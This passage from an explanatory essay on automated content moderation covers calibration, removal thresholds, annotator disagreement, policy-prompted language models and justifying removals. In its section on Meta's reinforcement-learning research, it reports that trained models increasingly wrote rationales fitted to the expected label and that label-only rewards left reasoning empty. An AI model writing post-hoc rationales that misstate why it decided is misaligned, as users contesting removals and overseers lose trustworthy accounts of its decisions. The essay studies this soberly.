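Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total number of predictions, acc is the share of the bin's predictions that were correct, and conf is the bin's average confidence. Suppose a classifier labels 600 posts with an average confidence of 0.95 and gets 85% right, and labels another 400 with an average confidence of 0.70 and gets 75% right. If each group is one bin, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08.

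Guo and colleagues found that large neural networks of the time were often overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can reduce the loss only by making its scores more extreme. In one experiment with images, a network's error rate on new examples fell from 29% to 27% while its probability estimates got worse. The researchers recommended temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a single number chosen on a separate set of labelled examples. This moves the scores towards or away from certainty without changing the predicted labels.

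Calibration describes groups of predictions, so a well-calibrated classifier can be wrong about a whole type of post. Suppose 100 posts all score 0.97. Ninety-seven are tributes to mass killers, and three are clips like the shopkeeper's, which the rule-writers would leave up. The classifier is perfectly calibrated on these posts, but it is wrong about all three clips.

A deeper problem is that calibration has to be measured against a true label. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that if the majority vote is used as that label, a model that predicts exactly how annotators will divide can look badly underconfident. Such a model reports 0.70 for the shopkeeper's clip, because 70% of annotators call it a violation. Its prediction matches the majority label for this clip and every other post, so its accuracy is 100% while its confidence in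 this case is only 0.70. The model could correct this mismatch only by reporting 1.0, which would hide the minority's disagreement.

They confirmed the effect on a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence followed from another. A perfect predictor of the human votes had an ECE of 0.25, which was worse than that of an ordinary language model with 74% accuracy. The language model's ECE was 0.14, and temperature scaling reduced it to 0.03.

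Baan and colleagues instead compare the model's probabilities with the annotators' votes on each item. With only two labels, the error is the difference between the score and the share of annotators who chose the label. A score of 0.97 for a clip that 70% of annotators would remove has an error of 0.27. Temperature scaling improved the language model's ECE but did little to make the model reflect human disagreement, reducing its average error on this measure only from 0.26 to 0.22.

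*Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects to treating an answer's share of the vote as the probability that it is correct. If annotators make random, independent mistakes and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows. A 60% vote on a large panel would then understate the probability that the majority is correct. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) explains that vote shares are calibrated probabilities only if, for example, answers that receive 60% of the vote are correct 60% of the time. Checking this requires correct answers from a source other than the vote.

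How far this objection applies depends on why the annotators disagree. A larger panel corrects mistakes such as a tired annotator misreading a caption. But if annotators disagree about whether vigilantes deserve praise, adding more of them only measures the division more precisely, because there is no correct answer for the shopkeeper's clip until the rule-writers decide what the rule means.

### Choosing a threshold

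A calibrated score can help a platform decide when to remove a post automatically, but only if the platform also decides how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rule. C_fp is the cost of removing an acceptable post, a false positive, and C_fn is the cost of leaving up a violation, a false negative. The expected costs are:

removing the post: (1 − p) × C_fp

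leaving it up: p × C_fn

Removal has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_fn. Rearranging this gives the threshold above which the platform should remove the post:

t* = C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If the platform considers wrongly removing a post three times as bad as wrongly leaving one up, then C_fp = 3, C_fn = 1, and the threshold is 0.75. The right action for the shopkeeper's clip then depends on whether 97% of posts that score 0.97 break the rule.

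| True rate among posts scored 0.97 | Expected cost of removal | Expected cost of leaving up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.97 |
| 0.49 | 1.53 | 0.49 |

Removal is clearly better if the score is accurate, but if only 49% of posts with that score break the rule, removing them does about three times as much harm as leaving them up. The platform would make this mistake on every such post, and its records would show a high confidence score each time.

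Whether to remove a post should depend on how bad each kind of error is, as well as on the probability of a violation. If the platform thought it five times worse to leave up a violation than to remove an acceptable post, the threshold would fall to 1/6, about 0.17, and the platform would remove the clip even at a true rate of 0.49. Choosing a threshold means deciding how much wrongful censorship to accept to prevent harm. The rule-writers should make that decision, but engineers may make it for them when they set the threshold to reach a precision target.

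Human review is a third option. If a review counts as a loss of 0.2 on the same scale and reviewers always make the right decision, the first platform should leave up posts below 0.20, remove those above about 0.93 and send the rest to reviewers. A clip with a true rate of 0.49 would go to a reviewer if its score were accurate.

### Disagreement and costly mistakes

The gap between 0.97 and 0.49 comes from *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026), which tested an anonymised commercial model from a new class called "System One" that returns probabilities instead of text. Checking a comment cost about $0.000025, cheap enough for a platform to score every post. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) benchmarks similar products on hate speech.

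Yadav used Civil Comments, a public dataset that records what fraction of human raters called each comment toxic. Most of his 142,658 comments came from a selection that deliberately overrepresented contested ones, and about 25,000 came from a random sample of ordinary traffic. When the model gave a comment in the random sample a 0.97 probability of being toxic, on average only 49% of raters had called it toxic. The expected calibration error (ECE), measured against the raters' fractions, was 0.33 for ordinary traffic. Recalibrating the scores reduced it to 0.13, still a substantial error.

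Yadav then tested whether the model was less confident about comments that divided the raters. He measured its uncertainty as 1 − |2p − 1|, which is 1 when the score is 0.5 and falls to 0 at either extreme. The shopkeeper's clip, at 0.97, would have an uncertainty of 0.06. To compare rankings, he used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contested comment ranks above a randomly chosen uncontested one. A random ranking scores 0.5, and ranking by the model's uncertainty scored 0.46, so the uncertainty did not help find comments that raters disagreed about.

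A second method worked much better. Along with the main question, Yadav had asked the model whether each comment was severely toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting, sexually explicit or an attack on someone's identity. For each answer he calculated the entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of an answer is highest when its probability, p, is 0.5. The average entropy across the six answers, which Yadav calls the decomposition-spread, detected contested comments with an AUROC of 0.75. A comment can receive a high overall toxicity score even if the model is unsure whether it is an insult, a threat or something else.

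The choice of questions mattered. Yadav had also asked about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person, but the spread over those answers scored only 0.52. The six useful questions matched categories that the dataset's raters had labelled. On 7,599 comments from a hate-speech dataset, the same six questions also scored only 0.52. To find contested clips of vigilantes, a platform would need questions about what divides its own reviewers, such as whether the caption praises the violence or the courage.

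The ranking reversed when the aim was to avoid serious mistakes. Yadav assigned a penalty of 5 to leaving up a toxic comment, 1 to removing an acceptable one and 0.5 to a human review, then compared ways of choosing which comments to escalate. The table shows the average penalty across different levels of automation.

| Which comments go to a person first | Average cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|
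| Best possible choice | 0.417 |
| Those with the model's own score nearest 0.5 | 0.504 |
| Those with a recalibrated score nearest the cost threshold | 0.504 |
| Those with the widest spread over sub-questions | 0.542 |
| Random choice | 0.546 |
| Those with a recalibrated score nearest 0.5 | 0.554 |

Contested comments were not the most useful ones to escalate. With these costs, the removal threshold is about 0.17. If half the raters consider a comment toxic, removing it has an expected cost of 0.5, the same as a review, so sending it to a person saves nothing. Escalating comments by the model's own uncertainty worked well largely by accident, because its scores were so inflated that a score of 0.5 corresponded to about 24% of raters considering the comment toxic, which is close to the threshold. Yadav recommends that platforms with properly calibrated probabilities instead rank comments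 by the expected cost of the better automatic action.

He repeated the comparison with 15 combinations of penalties, and the model's own uncertainty performed best in 12. All 15 penalized leaving up a toxic comment at least twice as heavily as removing an acceptable one, whereas the shopkeeper example treats wrongful removal as three times worse. The study therefore offers little guidance on which signal works best for a platform more concerned about wrongful removal.

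Specialist classifiers performed differently. On 435 comments that several systems had scored, Yadav compared how well two signals detected disagreement among raters.

| System | AUROC of its own uncertainty | AUROC of the spread over sub-questions |
|---|---|---|
| System One | 0.562 | 0.607 |
| gpt-oss-120b, a general language model | 0.582 | 0.663 |
| Detoxify (original), a toxicity classifier | 0.645 | 0.605 |
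| Perspective | 0.748 | 0.681 |
| Detoxify (trained on Civil Comments) | 0.773 | 0.741 |

The specialist classifiers' own scores were informative about disagreement among annotators, and adding the extra questions made the results worse. This fits the cross-entropy result, since a classifier trained on annotators' verdicts should learn where they tend to disagree. But Perspective and the second version of Detoxify were trained on Civil Comments, so their training data may have included the labels used in the test. The original Detoxify was trained on Wikipedia comments, so its 0.645 is better evidence of how well a specialist handles unfamiliar material.

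The table also weakens the main result. The spread outperformed System One's own uncertainty by 0.29 on the full dataset, but by only 0.045 on these 435 comments. Yadav acknowledges that the figures vary with the mix of comments. The full dataset heavily overrepresented contested comments, so a platform should not expect an AUROC of 0.75 on its own traffic. The finding about scores of 0.97 is less affected by this problem because it comes from the random sample.

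Yadav reports that System One's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of 13 out of 14 frontier models, but the test used just 56 comments, and he notes that a sample that small could easily miss a meaningful difference. The study is a preprint with a single author, who works at Google, which makes Perspective. Because the vendor is anonymous, other researchers can't yet repeat the test on the same product. The study's broader point about the two kinds of uncertainty doesn't depend on the vendor, though. An escalation system designed to reduce costs may send few contested posts to people, and one designed to find those posts may save little money.

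### Using a calibrated score

A calibrated score is useful for decisions about large numbers of posts. If a platform removes 1,000 posts that each scored 0.97, it can expect the people who labelled the training data to disagree with about 30 of the removals. It can use such estimates to set thresholds, plan how many reviewers it needs and detect changes. If reviewers label only 90% of the posts scoring 0.97 as violations next month, users may be posting different material or reviewers may be following new guidance.

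The score is less useful for describing a single post. Rieder and Skop note that Perspective's scores indicate how likely a reader is to perceive a comment as toxic, not how severe the comment is. A mild insult that everyone recognises can therefore score higher than a serious threat that some readers miss. Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, advised against fully automated moderation because its models would always make some mistakes. Even an accurate score may not justify a removal, because it doesn't explain how the post breaks the policy.

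Before relying on the classifier's score of 0.97, the platform in the running example could ask the rule-writers to label a random sample of 200 vigilante clips that scored above 0.95, without showing them the scores. If they would leave half of the clips up, the true rate of violations among such clips is about 0.50, give or take 0.07. That is well below the threshold of 0.75, so the platform should stop removing these clips automatically, however well calibrated the classifier is on other posts.

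## Language models that read the policy when they decide

Policy-as-prompt replaces a classifier's training labels with a prompt that the platform's software assembles for each post. The prompt contains task instructions, the policy, the post and a list of permitted answers. It sometimes also includes a few sample posts that do and do not break the rule.

Palla and colleagues built a small system of this kind to moderate requests to create playlists on a music platform. In the prompt, they told GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, that it was a content moderation assistant and gave it the name and description of each policy category. They restricted its output to those categories. A prompt for the shopkeeper's clip might contain the rule "Remove content that glorifies violence", some frames from the video, the caption, and a request to answer "remove" or "keep" and give a reason.

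The model calculates a raw score for each word, or part of a word, that could come next. If the answer has to begin with "remove" or "keep", the software can convert their raw scores, s_r and s_k, into a probability:

P(remove) = e^(s_r) / (e^(s_r) + e^(s_k))

If a language model gives the word "remove" a raw score of 4.5 and the alternative a score of 1.0, the probability of "remove" is 0.97. This number measures how strongly the model's training and the prompt together favour that word, whereas a classifier's 0.97 estimates how a particular group of annotators would label the clip. Until someone checks the language model's calibration, its 0.97 may not match anyone's labels.

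The model generates its verdict and rationale in sequence, one piece of a word at a time. If the prompt asks for the verdict first, the model produces it before any of the rationale. If the rationale comes first, the verdict depends partly on that text, but the rationale may still not describe what caused the verdict.

### Meanings that come from training

The policy text affects the verdict only through what the model learned in training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in vast amounts of web text, and so learns to associate "glorifies" with the contexts in which people use it. Developers then train it to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. If the prompt defines glorification as the celebration of cruelty, that definition can outweigh the associations from pretraining, but without a definition the model uses those associations to interpret the word.

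Palla and colleagues point out that an unwanted decision is hard to trace when the model reads the policy as it decides. The cause may be the policy's wording, the model's interpretation of it, or both. Labelled datasets have some protection against misreadings because individual errors can average out over thousands of examples, whereas a prompt has to convey the whole policy by itself.

They tested several versions of the same policy on 2,115 playlist requests. A version with altered punctuation and a more concise version had nearly the same average accuracy (0.789 and 0.790) but led to different labels for some requests. Changing a policy's punctuation could therefore change the outcome for particular users without visibly changing overall accuracy. A version with bullet points and sections was the most accurate, and a wordy one was the least. Adding facts and examples generally helped,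 though some categories benefited more than others.

### A test on Bluesky posts

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* measured how much policy text a model needs. Its dataset, ModerationBench, contains 4,000 Bluesky posts in four groups of 1,000: random posts, posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled, unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations such as news outlets. Two of the paper's co-authors judged every post, and a third resolved their disagreements.

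The researchers divided the policy into three parts: the labels, which name and describe the categories (242 words); the rationale, which gives the principles behind them (1,574 words); and the details, which give the scope and exceptions of individual labels (1,198 words). Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers took the details from Hive, whose software assigns many of Bluesky's labels automatically.

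Given only the category names, the models flagged far more random posts than the human annotators did. Adding the details roughly halved the number of flags and improved F1 scores by up to 25%. The models had apparently applied the category names more broadly than the annotators did, and the exceptions narrowed that interpretation. Still, 95–96% of a model's predictions stayed the same as the researchers changed the amount of policy text, because most posts were easy to classify without the extra text.

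The next table gives the results on random posts when the models had the complete policy.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's deployed system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Gemini isn't necessarily the better choice for removing posts automatically, even though its F1 score is nearly three times that of Bluesky's own system. The annotators considered only about 27 of the random posts (2.7%) unsafe. Gemini caught roughly 18 of them and wrongly flagged about 15 other posts. Bluesky's system caught about three and wrongly flagged none, so each system made about 24 mistakes. If a platform counts each wrongful removal as three missed violations, Gemini's total rises to about 54, while the total for Bluesky's system stays at about 24. The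 sample contains so few unsafe posts that a handful of different labels would change all these figures.

The models did better on posts that resembled earlier violations. The annotators judged 34.6% of these posts unsafe, and Gemini reached an F1 of 0.83. Bluesky's system scored zero only because the researchers had selected posts it had left unlabelled.

All these scores measure agreement with the co-authors, who were not expert moderators. Of the posts that Bluesky had labelled, they judged about 16% to be safe. Some of Bluesky's labels on those posts were probably mistakes, while others may reflect a different reading of the same policy.

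The researchers then asked the models to justify their verdicts on the labelled posts and to quote the policy passages that supported them. Gemma never cited 50.3% of the policy's 177 rules, and Qwen never cited 47.5%. Many of the uncited rules may not have applied to any of these posts, so the figures don't prove that the models overlooked them.

The rules that Gemma and Qwen cited differed more when their verdicts differed. The study ranked the rules by how often each model cited them and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical. The correlation was 0.82 on posts where the verdicts matched and 0.58 where they differed. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two citation patterns are identical, rose from 0.08 to 0.36. On posts that Gemma called rude and Qwen called safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen more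 often cited the exceptions to it.

Each model could therefore cite a real rule for its verdict, even when the two verdicts were opposite. When two of the authors reviewed these conflicts, their agreement was low both on which model had the better policy support (a kappa of 0.25) and on which had made the better decision (0.27). Some conflicts were easier to judge than others. When Gemma called adult content "sexual" and Qwen called it "porn", the reviewers preferred Gemma's decision 89% of the time. In the conflicts over rudeness, they agreed on the better decision in only 40% of cases.

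### Rules that conflict with a model's training

A platform may want to allow something that a model's developers trained it to treat as harmful. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) tested this with rules for four imaginary settings: live news comments, esports chat, shopping reviews and a coding forum. Anything the rules do not forbid is allowed. The esports rules, for example, ban insults based on gender but permit ordinary insults between players.

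GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.72 under the shopping rules, which ban all insults, but 0.51 under the more permissive esports rules. Dong and colleagues suggest that safety training can override permissive rules, so that models react to offensive words instead of applying the policy. That is plausible, but the drop in precision is weak evidence for it, because precision also falls when fewer comments break the rules. Insults were the most common violation in the data, so far fewer comments break the esports rules. A model that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 20% of acceptable comments under both sets of rules would have a precision of 0.73 if 40% of comments break the rules and 0.41 if 15% do, even though it follows both sets equally well.

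The Bluesky study is a better comparison because the posts and the policy stayed the same. It tested Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to detect a fixed list of harms, and the general model Meta developed it from. With Bluesky's policy in the prompt, Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.24 on random posts and the general model had 0.44. Training on one set of definitions probably made it harder for Llama Guard to apply a different set from the prompt.

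Dong and colleagues also conclude that asking a model to reason before answering can make it follow rules less closely. In their tests on unfamiliar rules, reasoning raised the average F1 of DeepSeek-v3.1 from 0.60 to 0.65 but lowered that of GLM-4.5 from 0.57 to 0.55. Adding two sample decisions to the prompt raised the average F1 across six models by 0.03. Three language models produced the benchmark's reference answers by labelling the comments, and people intervened only when all three disagreed. The models that Dong and colleagues tested are also no longer among the strongest.

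### Training a model to follow the supplied policy

Chakrabarti and colleagues at Zentropi trained CoPE, a nine-billion-parameter model, on examples that each contain a policy, a post and a label. The same post appears under policies that require opposite labels. For example, a subtle slight might violate a broad hate-speech policy that covers many groups, but not a narrow one that prohibits only violent threats against a few.

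This should work because using the policy lowers the cross-entropy loss. Suppose half the policies prohibit a post and half allow it. A model that ignores the policy and memorises which posts usually count as hate speech can do no better than a score of 0.5, which gives an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If it uses the policy, it can bring the loss close to zero.

The team wrote a moderate policy for each of seven subjects, such as hate speech and self-harm, and four stricter or more permissive versions of each policy. For some subjects, the team also made small changes to definitions, such as removing one group from a list of protected groups. This produced about 15 to 25 policies for each of those subjects.

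The method needs clear policies because, under a rule such as "prohibit offensive content about protected groups", a model could often find the right label from general associations with offensiveness. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore had a language model rephrase each policy and used an AI labelling tool to apply both wordings to the same posts. They examined the posts that received different labels and revised the policy until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. This procedure measures whether an AI tool applies two wordings the same way, although they describe their standard as agreement between human readers.

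CoPE's training also avoided policies that require a reader to infer an author's intentions, so it gives little assurance that the model can apply a rule like "Remove content that glorifies violence". The model may follow an explicit exemption for self-defence well, but without one it has to decide whether the rule covers violence in self-defence, as any other model would.

On Zentropi's own hate-speech test, which used posts and policies held back from training, CoPE had an F1 of 0.91 and GPT-4o had 0.87. On an outside hate-speech dataset, both scored 0.84. CoPE scored lowest on harassment, at 0.73, but GPT-4o scored only 0.30 there. The tests covered only English text, and GPT-4o is now an old model. CoPE can label a post in under 200 milliseconds, partly because its entire output is a single 0 or 1, so a platform that uses it has to find the reasons for a removal elsewhere.

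OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also takes a written policy as input, and anyone can download and run it. According to the comparison by Chakrabarti and colleagues, it produces several steps of reasoning and a classification. A reviewer can check that reasoning against the policy, but generating it takes more computing time than a one-character answer. IBM's Granite Guardian also accepts a policy in its prompt and returns a classification with a confidence score.

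### Meta's new enforcement systems

Meta plans to deploy the tools it was testing in March 2026 across its apps over the next few years, "once we've seen them consistently perform better than our current methods", according to a company statement quoted by Social Media Today. The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) quotes only the second half of that phrase and presents the improvement as already achieved.

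eMarketer's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale* reports that Meta does not plan to change its community guidelines, and that people will still handle account appeals and reports to law enforcement. If so, users may see the same public wording while a new system applies a different reading of it. Meta has also introduced an AI support assistant that, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, will let users see why it took their content down.

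A research paper by Meta's content moderation team, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), describes one way to train such systems. It is unclear whether the tools announced in March use this method. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. Meta's team compared each answer with the others in its group:

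advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four attempts at labelling a post receive rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. Training then shifts the model towards the correct answers.

In the paper's experiments, according to the trade publication PPC Land, rewarding only correct labels shrank the model's reasoning from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some of what remained was empty. The researchers then added rewards for the expected format, a suitable length and reasoning that applied the policy properly. For the last reward, they used a second language model or human annotations to check the reasoning against a list of criteria. This improved F1 by 12% on one task.

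Rewarding a model for reasoning from the policy trains it to give reasons, which label-only training tends to stop it doing. But the model may still interpret the policy differently from the people who wrote it. If the second model, which grades the rationales, also treats any approval of violence as glorification, it may give full marks to a rationale that ignores self-defence. PPC Land also reports that the trained models increasingly wrote rationales to fit the expected label.

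The system may better reflect the rule-writers' reading of the policy if they label its training examples. At Meta, policy teams typically begin the process by labelling several hundred examples themselves. Models that the researchers trained by reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched models trained conventionally on tens of thousands. A policy team could plausibly label a few hundred posts without a large outside workforce.

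One of the paper's techniques could undo some of that benefit. The researchers removed 76 of 677 examples because the model got them wrong on every attempt. This improved performance, perhaps because those examples gave noisy signals. But a model will also fail every time if the policy team's reading differs from the one it learned earlier. If the team had labelled vigilante clips as acceptable and the model always removed them, this filter would discard the examples that could correct the model.

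Reasoning also makes the confidence score harder to use. By the time the model gives its verdict, its reasoning has usually stated the conclusion, so the probability of the final word is close to 0 or 1. Meta's researchers sampled several lines of reasoning and averaged the results, which approximates:

P(remove | post, policy) = Σ P(reasoning | post, policy) × P(remove | reasoning, post, policy)

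If seven of ten attempts conclude that the shopkeeper's clip glorifies violence, the average is about 0.70, even though each attempt gives a probability near 0 or 1. The improvement from adding attempts levelled off after about four. Running the model several times can therefore reveal some uncertainty that a single answer does not show, but this variation within one model may not match disagreement among people.

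### Recognising an undecided case

A prompt that allows only "remove" or "keep" forces the model to choose one even when the policy supports both. Adding a third option for these cases is easy, but it helps only if the model uses it when the policy does support both.

In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar ability. They broke published platform policies into 93 small rules and recorded 92 relations between them, such as an exception that overrides a ban. They assembled 2,166 combinations of images and text about nudity, dangerous behaviour and injuries. A case is decidable if the available evidence leads to one outcome. It is underdetermined if the outcome could change with missing information about the audience or purpose, such as whether an image of an injury is for medical teaching.

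The models had to identify which cases were underdetermined. The scores are macro-F1 out of 100, and the human score is the average for two trained experts on a subset of the cases.

| Who judged | Score |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 64.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.6 |

On the full set, answering "underdetermined" every time would score about 37. Giving the models an explicit list of the rules and their relations raised scores by at most 5.5 points and lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.8. Asking the models to reason first made little difference to most scores but lowered Claude's by 4.4 points.

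Lu and colleagues suggest that stronger models may force a decision when they should leave the matter open, but their breakdown of the results doesn't clearly support this. In cases that were underdetermined whether the model saw the text, the image or both, GPT-5.4 had an accuracy of 10.6% and the smaller InternVL3.5-8B had 55.3%. In cases where any of these was enough to decide, GPT-5.4 scored 16.2% and InternVL 1.7%. A model that always forced a decision would have done well on the second group, and GPT-5.4 did not. InternVL seems to have mostly answered "underdetermined", which would explain its higher score on the first group.

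The models also did poorly when the researchers supplied the missing context. The best model gave the right outcome under every version of the context in 35.4% of cases, compared with 84.2% for the experts.

These cases are missing facts, but the shopkeeper's clip is hard to judge because "glorifies" has no settled definition. Even if a platform told the model that the clip has a general audience and no educational purpose, the word would still support either outcome. The study did not test vague wording, but given its results, a platform has little reason to rely on a model to notice the problem without help.

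### Written rules and earlier decisions

Rule-writers can also guide a model with precedents, which are cases that have already been decided. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested whether precedents add anything to written rules. They used Jev and Laya, two System One models that can also choose from a fixed list of answers. In one condition, each model received only the written rules. In the other, it also received the five most similar earlier posts and the decision on each.

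An answer counts as correct if the model names the rule that a post breaks, or correctly says that it breaks none.

| Test | Model | Rules only | Rules and precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | Jev | 52.7% | 65.1% |
| | Laya | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Wider Reddit test set | Jev | 48.4% | 53.6% |
| | Laya | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate-speech policy | Jev | 29.4% | 51.6% |
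| | Laya | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Precedents helped Jev in all three tests. The written rules alone had been a poor guide, since always answering "no rules broken" would have scored 50% in the Reddit tests.

In a further experiment, Mazzoni and Failla removed the text of Facebook's policy and replaced the names of its categories with arbitrary codes. Jev chose among the codes attached to the five similar posts, or answered that the post broke no rule. It was right 52.5% of the time, slightly more often than with the full policy and meaningful names. A system can therefore reproduce many past decisions without any information about what the rules say. Similar cases could be cited to justify such a decision, but someone would still have to show that the decisions in those cases followed from the policy.

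A model's accuracy also depends on which precedents it is given. The Bluesky study found that ten typical examples of each violation worked about as well as the written policy for Gemini, with an F1 of 0.59 against 0.60, but cost 2.7 times as much to run. When the researchers used the past violations most similar to each new post, the models flagged too many posts. Mazzoni and Failla used text versions of the same benchmark's posts and found that similar precedents raised Jev's F1 from 0.73 to 0.79.

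The difference probably comes from which decisions the models saw. The Bluesky study drew its similar examples only from posts that the platform had labelled as violations, and added safe posts without matching them to the post being judged. Mazzoni and Failla retrieved the most similar posts, whatever the decision on them had been. If a prompt presents the shopkeeper's clip alongside ten fight videos that moderators removed, the clip will look like another violation. Rule-writers who want to use precedents should therefore also record similar posts that they decided to keep.

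Mazzoni and Failla also asked whether Jev's confidence could determine which decisions need human review. They compared all its decisions with those made with a confidence of at least 0.8.

| Test | Accuracy overall | Share with confidence of at least 0.8 | Accuracy of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky posts | 86.7% | 71.9% | 94.3% |
| Six large Reddit communities | 65.1% | 45.0% | 79.5% |
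| Facebook policy, with coded categories | 51.0% | 35.5% | 75.8% |
| Wider Reddit test set | 53.6% | 41.0% | 67.6% |

Jev's more confident decisions were more accurate in every test, so sending the less confident ones to human reviewers would make sense. But the same confidence cut-off gave very different results across tests. On the wider Reddit set, nearly a third of the confident decisions were wrong about the outcome or the rule. Laya's confidence was no help on the Bluesky posts, where 63.4% of its confident decisions were correct, compared with 66.0% of all its decisions. A platform would need to test a cut-off on its own posts and policy before relying on it. Even then, high confidence about the shopkeeper's clip might mean only that moderators had removed the five most similar posts, perhaps before the rule-writers had considered self-defence.

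## What a justification contains, and how it differs from a score

Suppose the person who uploaded the shopkeeper's clip asks why the platform removed it. An engineer could reply that the classifier gave the clip a confidence score of 0.97. She could also test the post with parts deleted, and report that the score falls to 0.61 without the words "More of this please". This second reply is an explanation, an account of what caused the system's output. The uploader would not learn from either reply why praising the shopkeeper breaks a rule against glorifying violence.

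An explanation describes how a decision came about, while a justification gives reasons that make it acceptable. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what organisations should record about their decisions, adopts this distinction from *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026).

An explanation can be complete and accurate without justifying anything. If the classifier had learned to give high scores to videos from one city, an accurate explanation would reveal this and give the platform a reason to restore the clip. A justification can also be sound even if it played no part in the decision, as when a reviewer removes a post on a hunch and a colleague later finds the rule the post breaks.

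Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that understanding why an algorithm's decision is correct does more for fairness, trust and the ability to contest decisions than access to the algorithm's inner workings. But the wording of a vague rule may permit more than one outcome. When it does, a platform cannot show that its decision is correct, only that it is defensible and that the platform had a proper basis for choosing that outcome over the other.

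### The parts of a justification

To justify a decision under a vague rule, a platform needs to supply seven things.

| Part | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The rule and its version | The user checks the post against wording that took effect later |
| The reading of the vague term | Two people cite the same rule for opposite outcomes |
| The authority for that reading | Nobody can tell an annotator's guess from a policy team's decision |
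| The relevant facts of the post | Nobody can correct a mistake about what the post shows |
| The step from the facts to the outcome | The facts are true but have no bearing on the rule |
| The exceptions considered | A news report comes down despite an exception for news |
| The reason for rejecting the opposite outcome | The user can't tell whether anyone considered it |

Most of these parts have a counterpart in the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's layout of an argument, to which *Record Sufficiency* compares its own list of questions. The claim here is that the clip should come down, and the data supporting it are the facts of the clip. The warrant, which justifies the step from the data to the claim, is the rule under a particular reading. The backing, which supports the warrant, is the authority for that reading. The exceptions correspond to Toulmin's conditions of rebuttal.

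His layout also includes a qualifier, a word such as "presumably" that indicates how strongly the argument supports its claim. A confidence score most resembles this element, so an uploader who receives only the score doesn't learn why the clip was removed.

The last part of the table matters most in undecided cases, where the opposite outcome is also defensible. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) mentions Algocate, a tool that generates evidence for and against an automated decision. A platform could use a similar tool to set out the case for keeping a post before removing it.

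### Two justifications for the same clip

Suppose the policy team had ruled on vigilante clips on 4 May. If it had adopted a broad reading of "glorifies", the platform could justify removing the clip as follows:

> Version 12 of our violence policy, in force when you posted the clip, reads "Remove content that glorifies violence". On 4 May, our policy team adopted the reading that content glorifies violence if it praises a violent act or asks for more such acts. Your clip shows a shopkeeper knocking a man down, and your caption calls the shopkeeper a legend and asks for "more of this". The caption therefore praises a violent act and asks for others. Our exceptions for news reporting and for condemnation of violence don't apply. We considered whether you were praising only the shopkeeper's courage, but your request for more includes the blow.

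If the team had adopted a narrow reading on the same day, the platform could justify leaving the clip up:

> Version 12 of our violence policy, in force when the user posted the clip, reads "Remove content that glorifies violence". Under the reading our policy team adopted on 4 May, content glorifies violence if it celebrates cruelty or praises more force than someone needed to stop an attack or a crime. The clip shows a single blow that ends a burglary. The caption praises someone for stopping a crime and doesn't mock the burglar or his injuries, so the post falls outside the rule and needs no exception. We considered whether "More of this please" calls for vigilante attacks, but it names no target and doesn't urge force against anyone who isn't committing a crime.

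Both texts cite the same version of the same rule and describe the same clip. They differ in how they read "glorifies", and the reading determines which facts are relevant, so the number of blows matters under the narrow reading but not under the broad one. Each argument is valid given its reading, so the platform can decide between them only by checking which reading has authority behind it. In the running example, the policy team has adopted neither, so a platform writing an honest notice would have to admit that a reviewer, or nobody in particular, had chosen the reading.

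An engineer could attach the score of 0.97 to either text without editing the text. The score doesn't identify a version of the rule, because a classifier returns the same score under old and new wording until someone retrains it. It also contains no interpretation of the rule, no authority for an interpretation and no facts about the clip, so it can't show how the facts lead to an outcome. It doesn't show whether anyone considered an exception or the case for leaving the clip up. The category name that comes with the score identifies a policy heading, but engineers supplied that name when they set up the classifier.

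The score may still be a good reason to remove the clip, since people often act sensibly on evidence they can't turn into an argument. Whether a platform can do the same depends on what is wrong with relying on a score.

### Evidence about a class of posts

Even a calibrated score describes a group of posts, so a critic could object that it shows nothing about the shopkeeper's clip itself. Legal philosophers have long debated a similar puzzle about evidence in court.

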